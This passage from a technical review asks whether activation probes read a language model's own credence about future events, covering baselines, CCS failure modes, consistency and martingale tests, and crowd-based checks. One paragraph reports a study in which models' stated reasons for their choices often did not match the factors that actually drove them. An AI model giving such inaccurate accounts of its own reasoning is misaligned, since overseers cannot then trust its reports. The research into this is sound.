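*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried to rule this out by reading only the first 48 tokens of responses that had not yet stated an answer. A probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier on the words of the prompt and response, though only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong. On a second set of questions, designed to test the role of difficulty, features of the question predicted success about as well as the activations did. The probe could still distinguish between two answers to the same question,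 which those features cannot do.

### Baselines for a forecasting probe

These results suggest four baselines for a forecasting probe. Each should be trained on the same resolved questions as the probe and given the same text.

A researcher can compare the probe with four baselines. The first is the model's stated probability after recalibration, which shows whether the probe does more than correct the scale. The second is the output margin, also recalibrated. For a question with an open-ended answer, the researcher can ask the model whether its forecast is right and use the probability it gives to "True", which was the best output score in the work on factual recall. The third is a classifier trained on the words of the text the probe reads (the question, the news and any reasoning), which can detect easy topics and answers already drafted in the text. The fourth is a probe on another model's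 activations for the same text, trained to predict whether the original model's forecast will be right.

Sarfati and colleagues' study of news forecasts and Zhan and colleagues' study of deaths among cancer patients include only some of these.

| Baseline | Sarfati and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated stated probability | on maths, but not on forecasts | no, only new cut-offs for the yes/no answer |
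| Output margin | no | yes, as the probability of the answer |
| Text-only classifier | no, only a check on the length of the reasoning | yes |
| Another model's activations | no | in part, since the text classifier used another model's representations |

The medical study has the stronger comparisons and the smaller gain. Its probe outperformed the output probability by 0.011, close to the 0.008 that Villuri and colleagues found on logic problems with the same model, Qwen3-8B.

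Buckmann and colleagues found that activations gave better estimates of economic statistics in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, but the advantage was mainly over the number the model wrote. The average of many sampled answers would be harder to beat, because it can differ between counties even when the most likely answer is the same.

A forecasting study could combine the four baselines and then add the probe, as Li and colleagues did, but it would need many resolved questions. With 1,746 questions, their 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.039 was about ±0.013. With the 302 test questions in OpenForesight, a similar interval would be about ±0.03, so a gain of 0.02 would be indistinguishable from zero.

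## Whether the reading is the model's belief

Even a probe that beat all four baselines might not measure the model's credence. Its success would show that the activations contain useful information about the outcome, but activations also reflect other people's opinions, numbers in the prompt and the style of the text, any of which can help predict events. The difference matters to anyone who wants to check whether a model says what it believes, or to predict what it will do, but not to someone who only wants a good forecast.

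### What else a probe could read

Suppose the question is whether a central bank will cut interest rates in March, and the prompt contains several news articles and a prediction-market price of 0.80. Suppose also that the model's credence is 0.6, because one article reports high inflation, and that a probe reads 0.8.

The probe may have detected what most people expect. If the articles mention that most economists predict a cut, and economists are usually right about the next meeting, a probe that detected their opinion would be accurate on past decisions.

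The probe may also have recovered the market price from the prompt. When prompts included market data, Yang and colleagues found that most models' forecasts stayed close to the market price but were usually less extreme. Llama 4 Scout's forecasts, for example, were less extreme even when the market price was close to 0 or 1. If the price is 0.97 and the model's forecast is 0.85, a probe that copied the price would score better than the forecast whenever the event happened. The model would then appear to have a more accurate belief than the one it stated, even though the probe had only found a number in the prompt.

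The probe might instead respond to what a typical article would say. Language models learn to predict text, so their activations reflect which sentences are likely to appear in financial news. Journalists write mostly about outcomes they consider likely, so much of what makes a rate cut probable may also make "the bank will cut rates" sound natural.

Finally, a correctness probe may have detected only that the question looks easy, because central banks often signal their decisions in advance. In that case, the probe would read 0.8 even if the model had answered "no".

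These explanations are hard to rule out because the model's own credence may depend on the same things. A sensible forecaster, for example, takes the market price into account. The probe is wrong about the model only when its reading differs from the model's credence, as 0.8 differs from 0.6 here, and nobody can look up that credence to check.

### Arbitrary features and the consistency loss

Label-free probes are especially prone to this problem. The Google DeepMind paper *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that any yes/no feature of a question can satisfy the loss used in contrast-consistent search (CCS), which rewards confident predictions whose probabilities for "yes" and "no" add up to 1.

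Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q. The proof constructs a probe with

p⁺ = h(q)

p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The final reading, the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, is h(q). If h is 1 for questions that mention a river and 0 for all others, the probe will predict "yes" for every river question and "no" for the rest, even though its loss is zero.

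A second theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing both probabilities with 1 minus their value, so that (0.7, 0.3) becomes (0.3, 0.7), doesn't change the loss. This holds if the loss treats confidence near 0 and near 1 alike, as the team's corrected version does. The loss therefore can't be used to tell a 70% chance from a 30% chance on a single question.

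The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe can learn a feature only if the activations contain a suitable direction. For example, a probe that detects whether a text ends in "banana" or "shed" needs a direction that puts "yes" with "banana" and "no" with "shed" on one side and the other two combinations on the other. Subtracting the average "yes" and "no" activations doesn't remove this direction, because "banana" and "shed" each appear equally often in both groups.

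The team therefore tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Random words added to film reviews misled CCS, as they did in the tests by Laurito and colleagues.

A more realistic experiment used a character's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copied. It then gave a film review, followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The contrast pair completed "I think it is" with "positive" and with "negative". CCS and two other label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but mostly failed to detect whether the review was positive. For a model tuned to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat her opinion several times before the result was as clear.

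The probe may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. The team points out that it could instead have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks" matched the word at the end. Another experiment makes this explanation less likely. The examples in the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't include her opinion on the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed from the rest only in their starting weights, still gave her wrong answer. The other label-free methods remained accurate.

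An election question whose prompt quotes a confident analyst has much the same structure. A label-free probe could recover the analyst's forecast rather than the model's belief, and researchers couldn't detect this from the probe's low loss.

### Whether a short list would help

One possible reply is that only a few features behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's knowledge. The DeepMind team credits this reply to a 2022 essay by Collin Burns.

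The team doubts that the list of belief-like features would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the model's own. The team is arguing about what models probably contain and did not count such features in any model.

Even a short list of candidate features would be useful, though. If five features all give a probability between 0.70 and 0.75 for a rate cut, it hardly matters which one is the model's credence. If one gives 0.2 and another 0.8, researchers have to choose between them. Testing the features on past forecasting questions that experts got wrong would help, but a feature that predicted those outcomes might still not be the one the model relies on.

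### Salient features and items without an answer

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods in February 2026, including prompting and probes trained on easier tasks. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to judge which of two solutions to a maths problem was more correct. The team added to the prompt that a professor had given a certain answer, which they matched to one of the solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The team argues that the methods are more likely to pick up the professor's opinion because it is more salient to the model.

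Flaws in the methods may not explain the whole drop. The model had no information showing that the professor's answers were random, and it is reasonable to trust a professor about maths. If the professor's opinion changed the model's own judgement, a probe whose output changed with it was measuring that judgement correctly. For forecasts, where expert opinion is often good evidence, it would be even harder to tell whether the probe had failed or the model's judgement had changed.

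In the experiments with unbalanced maths data, CCS and a related method did at least as well as with balanced data when every solution in the training set was wrong, but much worse when every solution was right. Subtracting the averages should remove the difference between true and false in both cases, so the first result is hard to explain. Without an explanation, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to forecasting questions, even though most of them resolve "no" and may therefore be closer to the all-wrong case.

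In the test that mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as the claim that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty, the political claims should have received middling scores. To measure whether they did, the team defined relative confidence as

½Var(M) / [½Var(M) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_M − μ_P)²]

Var(M) and Var(P) are the variances of the maths and political scores, and μ_M and μ_P are their averages. The result is near 100% if the political scores cluster tightly around the average maths score, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

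Every method that trained without labels or on an easier task scored below 60%, although some ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. If the two averages are equal, 60% means that the political scores are spread about 82% as widely as the maths scores, so the scores would be nearly as decisive for gun rights as for arithmetic.

A low figure can also arise when the political claims, as a group, score differently from the maths. If every political claim got the same score, about 1.15 standard deviations from the maths average, relative confidence would still be only 60%. CCS scores did separate the two groups in this way. Repeated prompting, which used the model's own answers as examples for the next round, ranked the maths solutions well but was overconfident about politics. A probe trained on correct labels, with 0.5 as the target for political claims, handled both kinds of item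 much better, so the activations contained enough information to treat them differently.

Political value claims resemble open empirical questions in that the model can't look up the answer, people disagree, and the training text contains many confident opinions. But a score of 0.9 for a value claim may only reflect agreement with it, whereas 0.9 may be exactly right for an open empirical question, such as whether a governing party far ahead in the polls the day before an election will win. The results are therefore a reason to distrust high readings from these methods, but they don't show how overconfident the methods would be about forecasts. Questions with known odds would be a closer test.

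### Four requirements for a belief

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein argued that CCS can't measure how strongly a model believes something. They later proposed, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), four requirements for calling an internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each requirement is a matter of degree, and the better a state meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

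**Accuracy** means that readings are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score measures this for credences. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude future events from this test, along with most of economics and any unsettled science. A researcher probing the statement that Party X will win the next election can check accuracy only on other questions.

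Settled questions have another drawback: "true", "true and easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners" nearly always coincide on them, but can differ on questions that are still open. Good calibration doesn't solve this either, because a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person, a point Keeling and Street cite.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but rejected this because reasonableness is much harder to test. Reasonableness is arguably the better standard for forecasts, since a credence of 0.8 can be reasonable even if the event doesn't happen. They also suggest testing calibration with claims whose truth a model can't know, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars, which should get a credence of 0.5.

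**Coherence** can be checked while the question is still open. The readings have to obey the rules about opposites and combinations that label-free methods rely on, and they shouldn't change when the statement is reworded. The same probe also has to work on combinations such as "Party X will win and turnout will exceed 60%", not just on simple statements. But the readings would also pass these checks if they reflected someone else's consistent opinions rather than the model's.

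**Uniformity** requires that the same way of reading the activations work across subjects. Meeting this requirement would justify training a probe on cities and applying it to elections. The poor transfer between factual tasks is evidence against uniformity, at least for simple linear probes. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity partly as a practical matter, so a method that specified which layer to read for each kind of statement could also satisfy it. Researchers can test a probe on resolved questions on neighbouring subjects, but to apply it to an unresolved election, they have to assume that the election is not an exception.

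**Use** means that the model relies on the state to produce its output. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it choose the newspaper, this is evidence that the model uses that representation.

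Before the election result is known, a researcher could push the model's activations towards "Party X will win" and ask it which party's tax plans a company should prepare for. Sarfati and colleagues ran a similar test when they removed news articles and found that the probe's reading usually moved with the model's stated confidence. But they changed the evidence rather than the activations, so the reading and the stated confidence could have responded to the evidence separately.

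The table applies the requirements to the election statement and shows whether a probe that had only picked up a market price from the prompt would meet them.

| Requirement | Can it be checked before the election? | Would a market price pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | only on other questions | yes, where markets are accurate |
| Coherence | yes | largely, if there are prices for the related statements |
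| Uniformity | only on other subjects | no, because most statements have no price |
| Use | yes | yes, if the model relies on the price |

The uniformity requirement can show that a probe is tracking the market price rather than the model's belief. General opinion is harder to rule out, because people have opinions on most subjects, their opinions are often right, and a model may rely on them. If the model always does so, whatever the subject, it is hard to say how its own belief differs from its estimate of what people think.

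### One number behind many answers

Keeling and Street distinguish two views of credence. On the first, a credence is a real mental state that, together with desires, causes behaviour. On the second, it is a way of summarising a pattern of choices. Most probing research looks for something like the mental state, but credences in the second sense are easier to test because the test needs only the model's outputs.

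*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, September 2026) tests whether a single number can predict a model's answers and choices. It covers nine models and 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average result. The last task is the closest to an open empirical question, although the experiments had already taken place.

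For each case, a model gave 16 separate responses: a numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales and 13 yes/no decisions. Twelve of the decisions came with explicit instructions in three equivalent forms. One form was a bet. For example, a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 otherwise is worth taking when the probability is above 1/3. In the other two forms, the model was told to act if the probability was above 33.3%, or that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm.

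Smolin and Wilder then inferred one number z for each case, on a scale from 0 to 1. They assumed that a model's stated probability varies around z and that each decision follows

log-odds of choosing "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

Each type of decision has its own α and β, with β above zero, so a higher z makes "yes" more likely. A large β means the model switches sharply from "no" to "yes" as z passes some threshold. If β is 4 and the threshold is 1/3, a model with z = 0.6 takes the bet 99% of the time, and one with z = 0.3 takes it 35% of the time.

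To test the idea, they inferred z from the probability questions and used it to predict the decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the responses correctly in about 80% to 95% of comparisons and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. Predictions for the weaker models were much less accurate. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate on kinds of instruction and subjects that were not used to fit the formula.

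The stated probability was also a good measure of z. In the best models, it alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet, while the strongest models showed little of this kind of framing effect.

These results support calling z a belief in the second sense. They don't show where z is in the activations, or whether it is in one place. They also don't rule out the rival explanations, since a model that copied a market price and acted on it consistently would also base its answers on a single number. But z is a better target for a probe. Researchers could infer z for questions that are still open and train the probe to predict it, without waiting for outcomes.

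Researchers would have to decide when to read the activations, because the probability a model gives changes as it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five different lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation within a case depended on which line of reasoning preceded the answer. A probe that reads only the prompt therefore can't measure the belief a model reaches after a particular line of reasoning.

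### When choices and readings come apart

Other studies find a much weaker link between beliefs and choices. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B to recover hidden facts in games, such as an opponent's strategy or secret card. In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the models' written guesses. Yet the models often chose poor moves, and acting optimally on the probes' readings would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games.

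Sobotka and colleagues conclude that models fail to turn their beliefs into actions. They define an internal belief as the most accurate information a linear probe can recover, which they say need not be a belief in the philosophical sense. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, the same evidence could mean that the probes found information the models hardly use. Pushing the activations towards a particular belief had only a weak effect on the chosen move, which supports this interpretation.

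But part of the problem seems to be choosing a good move. Writing the probe's reading into the prompt gave it more influence over the models' choices but did not consistently improve their payoffs. In the repeated games, the models also had to answer with a single letter, which left them little room to work out the best move.

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked twelve models questions that are nearly impossible to predict, such as whether an asset's price will be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. They gave a probability 6.5% of the time when shown only the question and 54.0% of the time when also shown a panel of technical market indicators, although the probabilities themselves barely changed. In a separate comparison, a panel of invented numbers raised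 the rate from 24.5% to 36.8%, about as much as a real panel, which raised it to 37.6%.

This shows that something other than the stated probability affects whether a model answers. It is weaker evidence that models act against their beliefs, because "51%" is still an uncertain answer. When Aggarwal counted only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50%, the rate with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 7.5%. The rate is also an average over models that differed widely, since four never gave a probability with any panel and three gave one regardless of the panel.

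*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found that a model's stated belief and its move can disagree in a chess-like game with hidden information. It also cites a study in which models' bets on prediction markets often contradicted the confidence they had stated separately.

The disagreement with Smolin and Wilder probably arises partly because the decisions they studied follow almost directly from a probability, while a good poker move also depends on the stakes and the other players. Model strength matters too. Smolin and Wilder found that a single number fitted weaker models' answers and choices less well, and the forecasting probes so far have mostly read small open models.

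Asking a model what influenced its choice does not reliably settle what a probe has read. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high for safety, efficacy and two other attributes. A simple formula fitted to earlier choices predicted new ones 80.4% of the time. But the attribute the models named as most important matched the one with the most weight in the formula only 61% of the time. In the central bank example, a model could likewise say that it had relied on the inflation figures when its forecast mostly followed the market price.

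## Tests that need no outcomes

Researchers can't score a forecast about the Rhine in August 2027 until the month is over, but they can test a probe's readings before then. Readings for related questions should be consistent with each other, and they should not drift in a predictable direction as news arrives. Researchers can also compare the readings with known odds or with people's forecasts. Nearly all the evidence on these tests comes from probabilities that models or people stated, not from probes.

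### Betting against inconsistent forecasts

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that the Rhine will fall below the mark and 0.6 that it won't. A bettor sells the model two tickets for 0.6 each, one that pays 1 if the river falls below the mark and one that pays 1 if it doesn't. The bettor collects 1.2, pays out 1 either way, and keeps 0.2. If the credences had added up to 0.8, the bettor could have made the same profit by buying both tickets.

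Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used this idea to test forecasts on ten logical relations. They imagine a market in which prices move as the bettor trades. Moving a price from f to p earns ln(p/f) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't. The size of a violation is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. For forecasts f and g of an event and its opposite, it is

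V = −2 ln(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g))

Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 give V = 0.041. The team counts a V of 0.01 or more as a failure. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, whose total is 0.1 away from 1, give a V of about 0.01. The total of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.1 away from 1, but V is 0.057 because the same gap increases V more when a forecast is close to 0 or 1.

The team tested language models from 2024 on questions from forecasting platforms and on questions generated from news articles. All the events happened after the models' training cutoffs. The table gives the correlation across models between average violation and Brier score, so a positive number means less consistent models tended to be less accurate.

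| Check | Condition | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
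| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | the same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B)P(B) + P(A given not B)P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

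With only 12 to 14 forecasters in each comparison, a correlation below about 0.55 could easily be due to chance. Better models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores on the same two sets, not far below the correlations for all ten checks combined. The conditional check's correlations were clearly higher than the exam's.

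A possible reason is that some checks are too easy. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 0.5 passes the "negation", "paraphrase" and "expected evidence" checks. Under the conditions in the table, it also passes "consequence", "and-or", "and" and "or". It fails only "but" and the two conditional checks, and these three had the highest correlations on the news questions.

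Making forecasts more consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Adjusting a model's forecasts to remove violations of negation or paraphrase made them more consistent on those checks, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. Training on outcomes had mixed effects on consistency. Chandak and colleagues ran the ten checks on Qwen3-8B before and after training it to forecast, and the checks used questions that resolve as late as 2028. Total violations fell by 15%, but violations of negation rose by 46%.

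### Checking all the relations at once

Forecasts can pass separate checks and still fail to fit together as a whole. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, therefore search for the best combination of bets across every event in a set. Their measure is

ℓ = max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The result is also the smallest ℓ for which changing each forecast by at most ℓ could make the whole set consistent. For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6, ℓ is 0.1, because both could move to 0.5.

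Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. Average ℓ ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91.

Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency, since 95% of its answers were identical across five attempts. Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, increased the inconsistency. Putting all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt almost eliminated it. Questions about returns two, five and ten years ahead gave average values of 0.007 to 0.008, which could be calculated without waiting for those dates.

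A forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still make terrible forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. They also warn that the measure describes a model's responses, which may not match its beliefs.

### Running the checks on a probe

To run these checks on a probe, a researcher would write each related question as a separate prompt with the same news, take a reading from each, and compute the violations as before. For conditional checks, the prompt could begin "Suppose that Party X wins". With a correctness probe, the researcher would have to convert the readings into probabilities of "yes" before computing violations.

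Some consistency comes from the way a probe works. A linear probe that gives 0.7 for "yes" implies 0.3 for "no" whatever the activations contain, and contrast-consistent search (CCS) averages its "yes" and "no" readings into one number. The negation check is therefore informative only if the researcher writes a second question about the opposite event and takes a separate reading for it.

Recalibration can also create violations. Suppose a probe gives 0.7 for "the river will fall below the mark" and 0.3 for "the river will stay at or above it". Correcting both for a base rate of 30% instead of 50% changes them to 0.50 and 0.16, which add up to only 0.66. The second statement should be corrected to a base rate of 70%, because if the first kind of event happens 30% of the time, its opposite happens 70% of the time.

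*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that inconsistent reports mean either that the model's beliefs break the rules of probability or that the measurement method does not capture them faithfully. If the model's stated probabilities on the same questions are consistent but the probe's readings are not, the problem is more likely in the probe.

Passing a check is also not evidence in a probe's favour if the check was part of its training. The CCS loss penalises readings for "yes" and "no" that don't add up to 1, so a low violation of negation shows only that the training worked. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), a language model trained to avoid losing bets became far more consistent on negation, but a run without the betting term showed that much of the gain came from another part of the training, which already taught the model this rule. The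 conditional checks would be a better test of a CCS probe because its training doesn't include them.

### Predictable changes of mind

A forecaster who is at 0.6 today and expects to be at 0.7 tomorrow already has a reason to move to 0.7. A rational credence therefore equals the average of the credences it might become:

E[b_(t+1) | b_t] = b_t

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The credence can still move a lot. If a poll due tomorrow is equally likely to raise it from 0.6 to 0.8 or lower it to 0.4, its expected value after the poll is still 0.6.

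In *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), the test is a straight line fitted to many changes in credence:

b_after − b_before = β₀ + M × b_before + error

For a rational forecaster, M is 0. A positive M means that higher credences tend to rise more than lower ones, which the team calls entrenchment. A negative M means that high credences tend to fall and low ones to rise, a sign of overreaction. Because M is a slope, it doesn't detect a drift that affects all credences equally. If every reading rose by 0.05 a day, M would be 0, so a researcher should check β₀ as well.

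The team tested six models on forecasting questions, opinion questions and decisions about academic papers. Another language model estimated the credence expressed at each step of their reasoning. When the models reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts and 0.103 on opinion questions. An M of 0.037 means that a credence of 0.9 rises by about 0.03 more per step than a credence of 0.1. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, none of the 18 results differed significantly from zero.

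Forecasting set-ups with M further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. This supports using the test where outcomes are missing, though the correlation doesn't show that entrenchment caused the errors. The models received no new information while they reasoned, so the results don't show how they would respond to news.

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) computed probabilities from the model's output scores, so it didn't need a judge. Llama-3.1-8B answered the same common-sense question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A probe's readings could drift in the same way when a prompt gets longer, even if the added text contains no new information.

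### Noise and news

Errors in measuring credences can make a rational forecaster fail the martingale test. A reading that is too high by accident will usually be followed by a lower one, which looks like overreaction. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that a rational forecaster's measured slope tends towards

M = −σ²/(v + σ²)

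where v is the variance of the true credences and σ² is the variance of the errors. With standard deviations of 0.2 for the credences and 0.1 for the errors, M is −0.2, several times larger than the entrenchment that He and colleagues found on forecasts. Noise can't explain their positive scores, however, because it pushes M downwards.

The remedy uses the reading from one step earlier:

M = Cov(b_(t+1) − b_t, b_(t−1)) / Cov(b_t, b_(t−1))

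The correction works if errors at different times are unrelated. In a simulation of a rational forecaster with noisy readings, it changed M from −0.035 to 0.002. Akke and colleagues then applied it to five language models choosing biochemical experiments. The models overreacted to new results, most strongly at the first step. This task is closer to forecasting from daily news than to reasoning without new evidence.

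They also compared how far credences moved with how much uncertainty fell. For a yes/no question with credence b, the sum of the squared changes in b should on average equal the fall in b(1 − b). If a credence goes straight from 0.5 to 0.9, its squared change is 0.16, and b(1 − b) also falls by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09. If it goes from 0.5 to 0.9, back to 0.5 and up to 0.9 again, the squared changes add up to 0.48, but b(1 − b) still falls by only 0.16 overall. One such path doesn't prove anything, but if the squared changes exceeded the fall on average across many questions, that would indicate overreaction or noise.

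To apply these tests to a probe, a researcher could add each day's news to the prompt and read the probe at the same position each time, over hundreds of questions. Leaving out questions that resolve early would bias the results. Suppose a leader has a 30% chance of resigning by December, with 15% falling before June and 15% after. If the leader is still in office in June, the credence should be 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. A researcher who kept only the open questions would therefore see a predictable fall from 0.30 to 0.18. Including the leaders who resigned, with a final value of 1, brings the average back to 0.30.

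Readings can also change too slowly. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) describes forecasters who are reluctant to move far from their last forecast, so they compromise between it and the one the evidence supports. If news justifies a move from 0.5 to 0.7 but the forecast moves only to 0.6, the next rise is predictable. A probe that averages activations over the whole prompt might also update too slowly, because older articles would reduce the effect of today's. The researcher can test whether yesterday's change in the reading predicts today's change.

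### Questions with known odds

The text of a constructed question determines the right probability, as in the dice experiment. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a bag contains 70% red balls or 30%. After one red ball is drawn and put back, the probability that the bag is the mostly red one is 0.70. After a second red ball, it is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84. Comparing a probe's readings with these numbers tests whether each reading is accurate and whether the readings change by the right amount with new evidence.

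Knowing the true odds also removes most of the luck from scoring. Aldous (2019) measures accuracy by the typical distance between forecasts and true probabilities, which a researcher can compute directly when the odds are known. If the true chance is always 0.7, a researcher who knows this needs only one question to tell a forecaster who says 0.7 from one who says 0.8, while a researcher who has only outcomes needs over 300 of them to do so with reasonable confidence.

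Questions about bags of balls, like the dice questions, though, contain all the information needed to answer them, so a probe that works on them may not work on questions about the Rhine.

### Crowds and markets

A researcher can also use a market price or a crowd's forecast as a substitute for the unknown probability, and measure how far the probe's readings are from it. But when the substitute is wrong, this test can penalize a probe that is more accurate than the substitute. If the true probability is 0.6 and the price is 0.7, a probe that reads 0.6 gets a squared error of 0.01, while a probe that copies the price gets an error of zero.

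A more demanding test would use later prices. Suppose the probe reads 0.8 when the price is 0.6. If prices tend to move towards the probe's readings over the following weeks, the probe has picked up information that the earlier prices did not reflect. The researcher can check this long before the questions resolve, and a probe that only copies the current price would fail. The test would only work for questions with an active market, which excludes most unmeasured quantities.

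*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers when a question may never resolve. The organiser divides people with good track records into two separate teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Forecasters can also match each other without careful work. If everyone expects everyone else to answer 0 to a question about deaths from future pandemics, answering 0 earns the highest reward. The method therefore relies on forecasters knowing that at least some of the others will work hard and expecting careful work to lead to similar answers.

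In a test of this, 1,284 online participants forecast things like the weather and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate in their central estimates, and both beat the lottery group. When participants had to describe a range of outcomes, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better.

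In a second study, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Independent groups can agree and still be wrong, however. The median forecast for 2020 without any new policy was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was almost 379,000. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) nonetheless recommends the method for long-range questions that are hard to score objectively.

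A researcher could evaluate a probe against the human panel's median estimate. For the wells in an untested district, that median may be the best available substitute for outcomes. A panel of language models would be cheaper, but models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. A probe trained to predict the human panel's median could learn to read the model's prediction of what other people think instead of the model's own credence.

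### Passing without forecasting

Some of these tests are easy to pass without any insight into the question. Suppose 30% of the events in a set will happen. The table compares a probe that always gives 0.3 with one that copies a market price from the prompt.

| Test | Always 0.3 | Copied market price |
|---|---|---|
| Ten consistency checks | passes six | passes if prices for the related questions are consistent |
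| Martingale test | passes, because the reading never changes | passes if price changes are unpredictable |
| Known odds | fails | has no price to copy |
| Distance from the market price | does well if most prices are near 0.3 | perfect score |
| Predicting later price changes | fails if price changes are unpredictable | fails |

A researcher can detect a constant answer by checking whether the readings differ between questions, and can prevent copying by removing prices from the prompt. General opinion is harder to remove because the news articles that the model needs for its forecast also contain it. Researchers also can't identify questions that most people got wrong without knowing the outcomes.

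## Testing a probe against outcomes

Comparing readings with outcomes can distinguish an accurate probe from one that reflects popular opinion. A researcher can do this quickly with a backtest, which poses resolved questions as if they were still open. A forward test is slower because the researcher records the readings first and then waits for the questions to resolve. Backtests are vulnerable to leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the model or the probe before scoring.

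### How backtests leak

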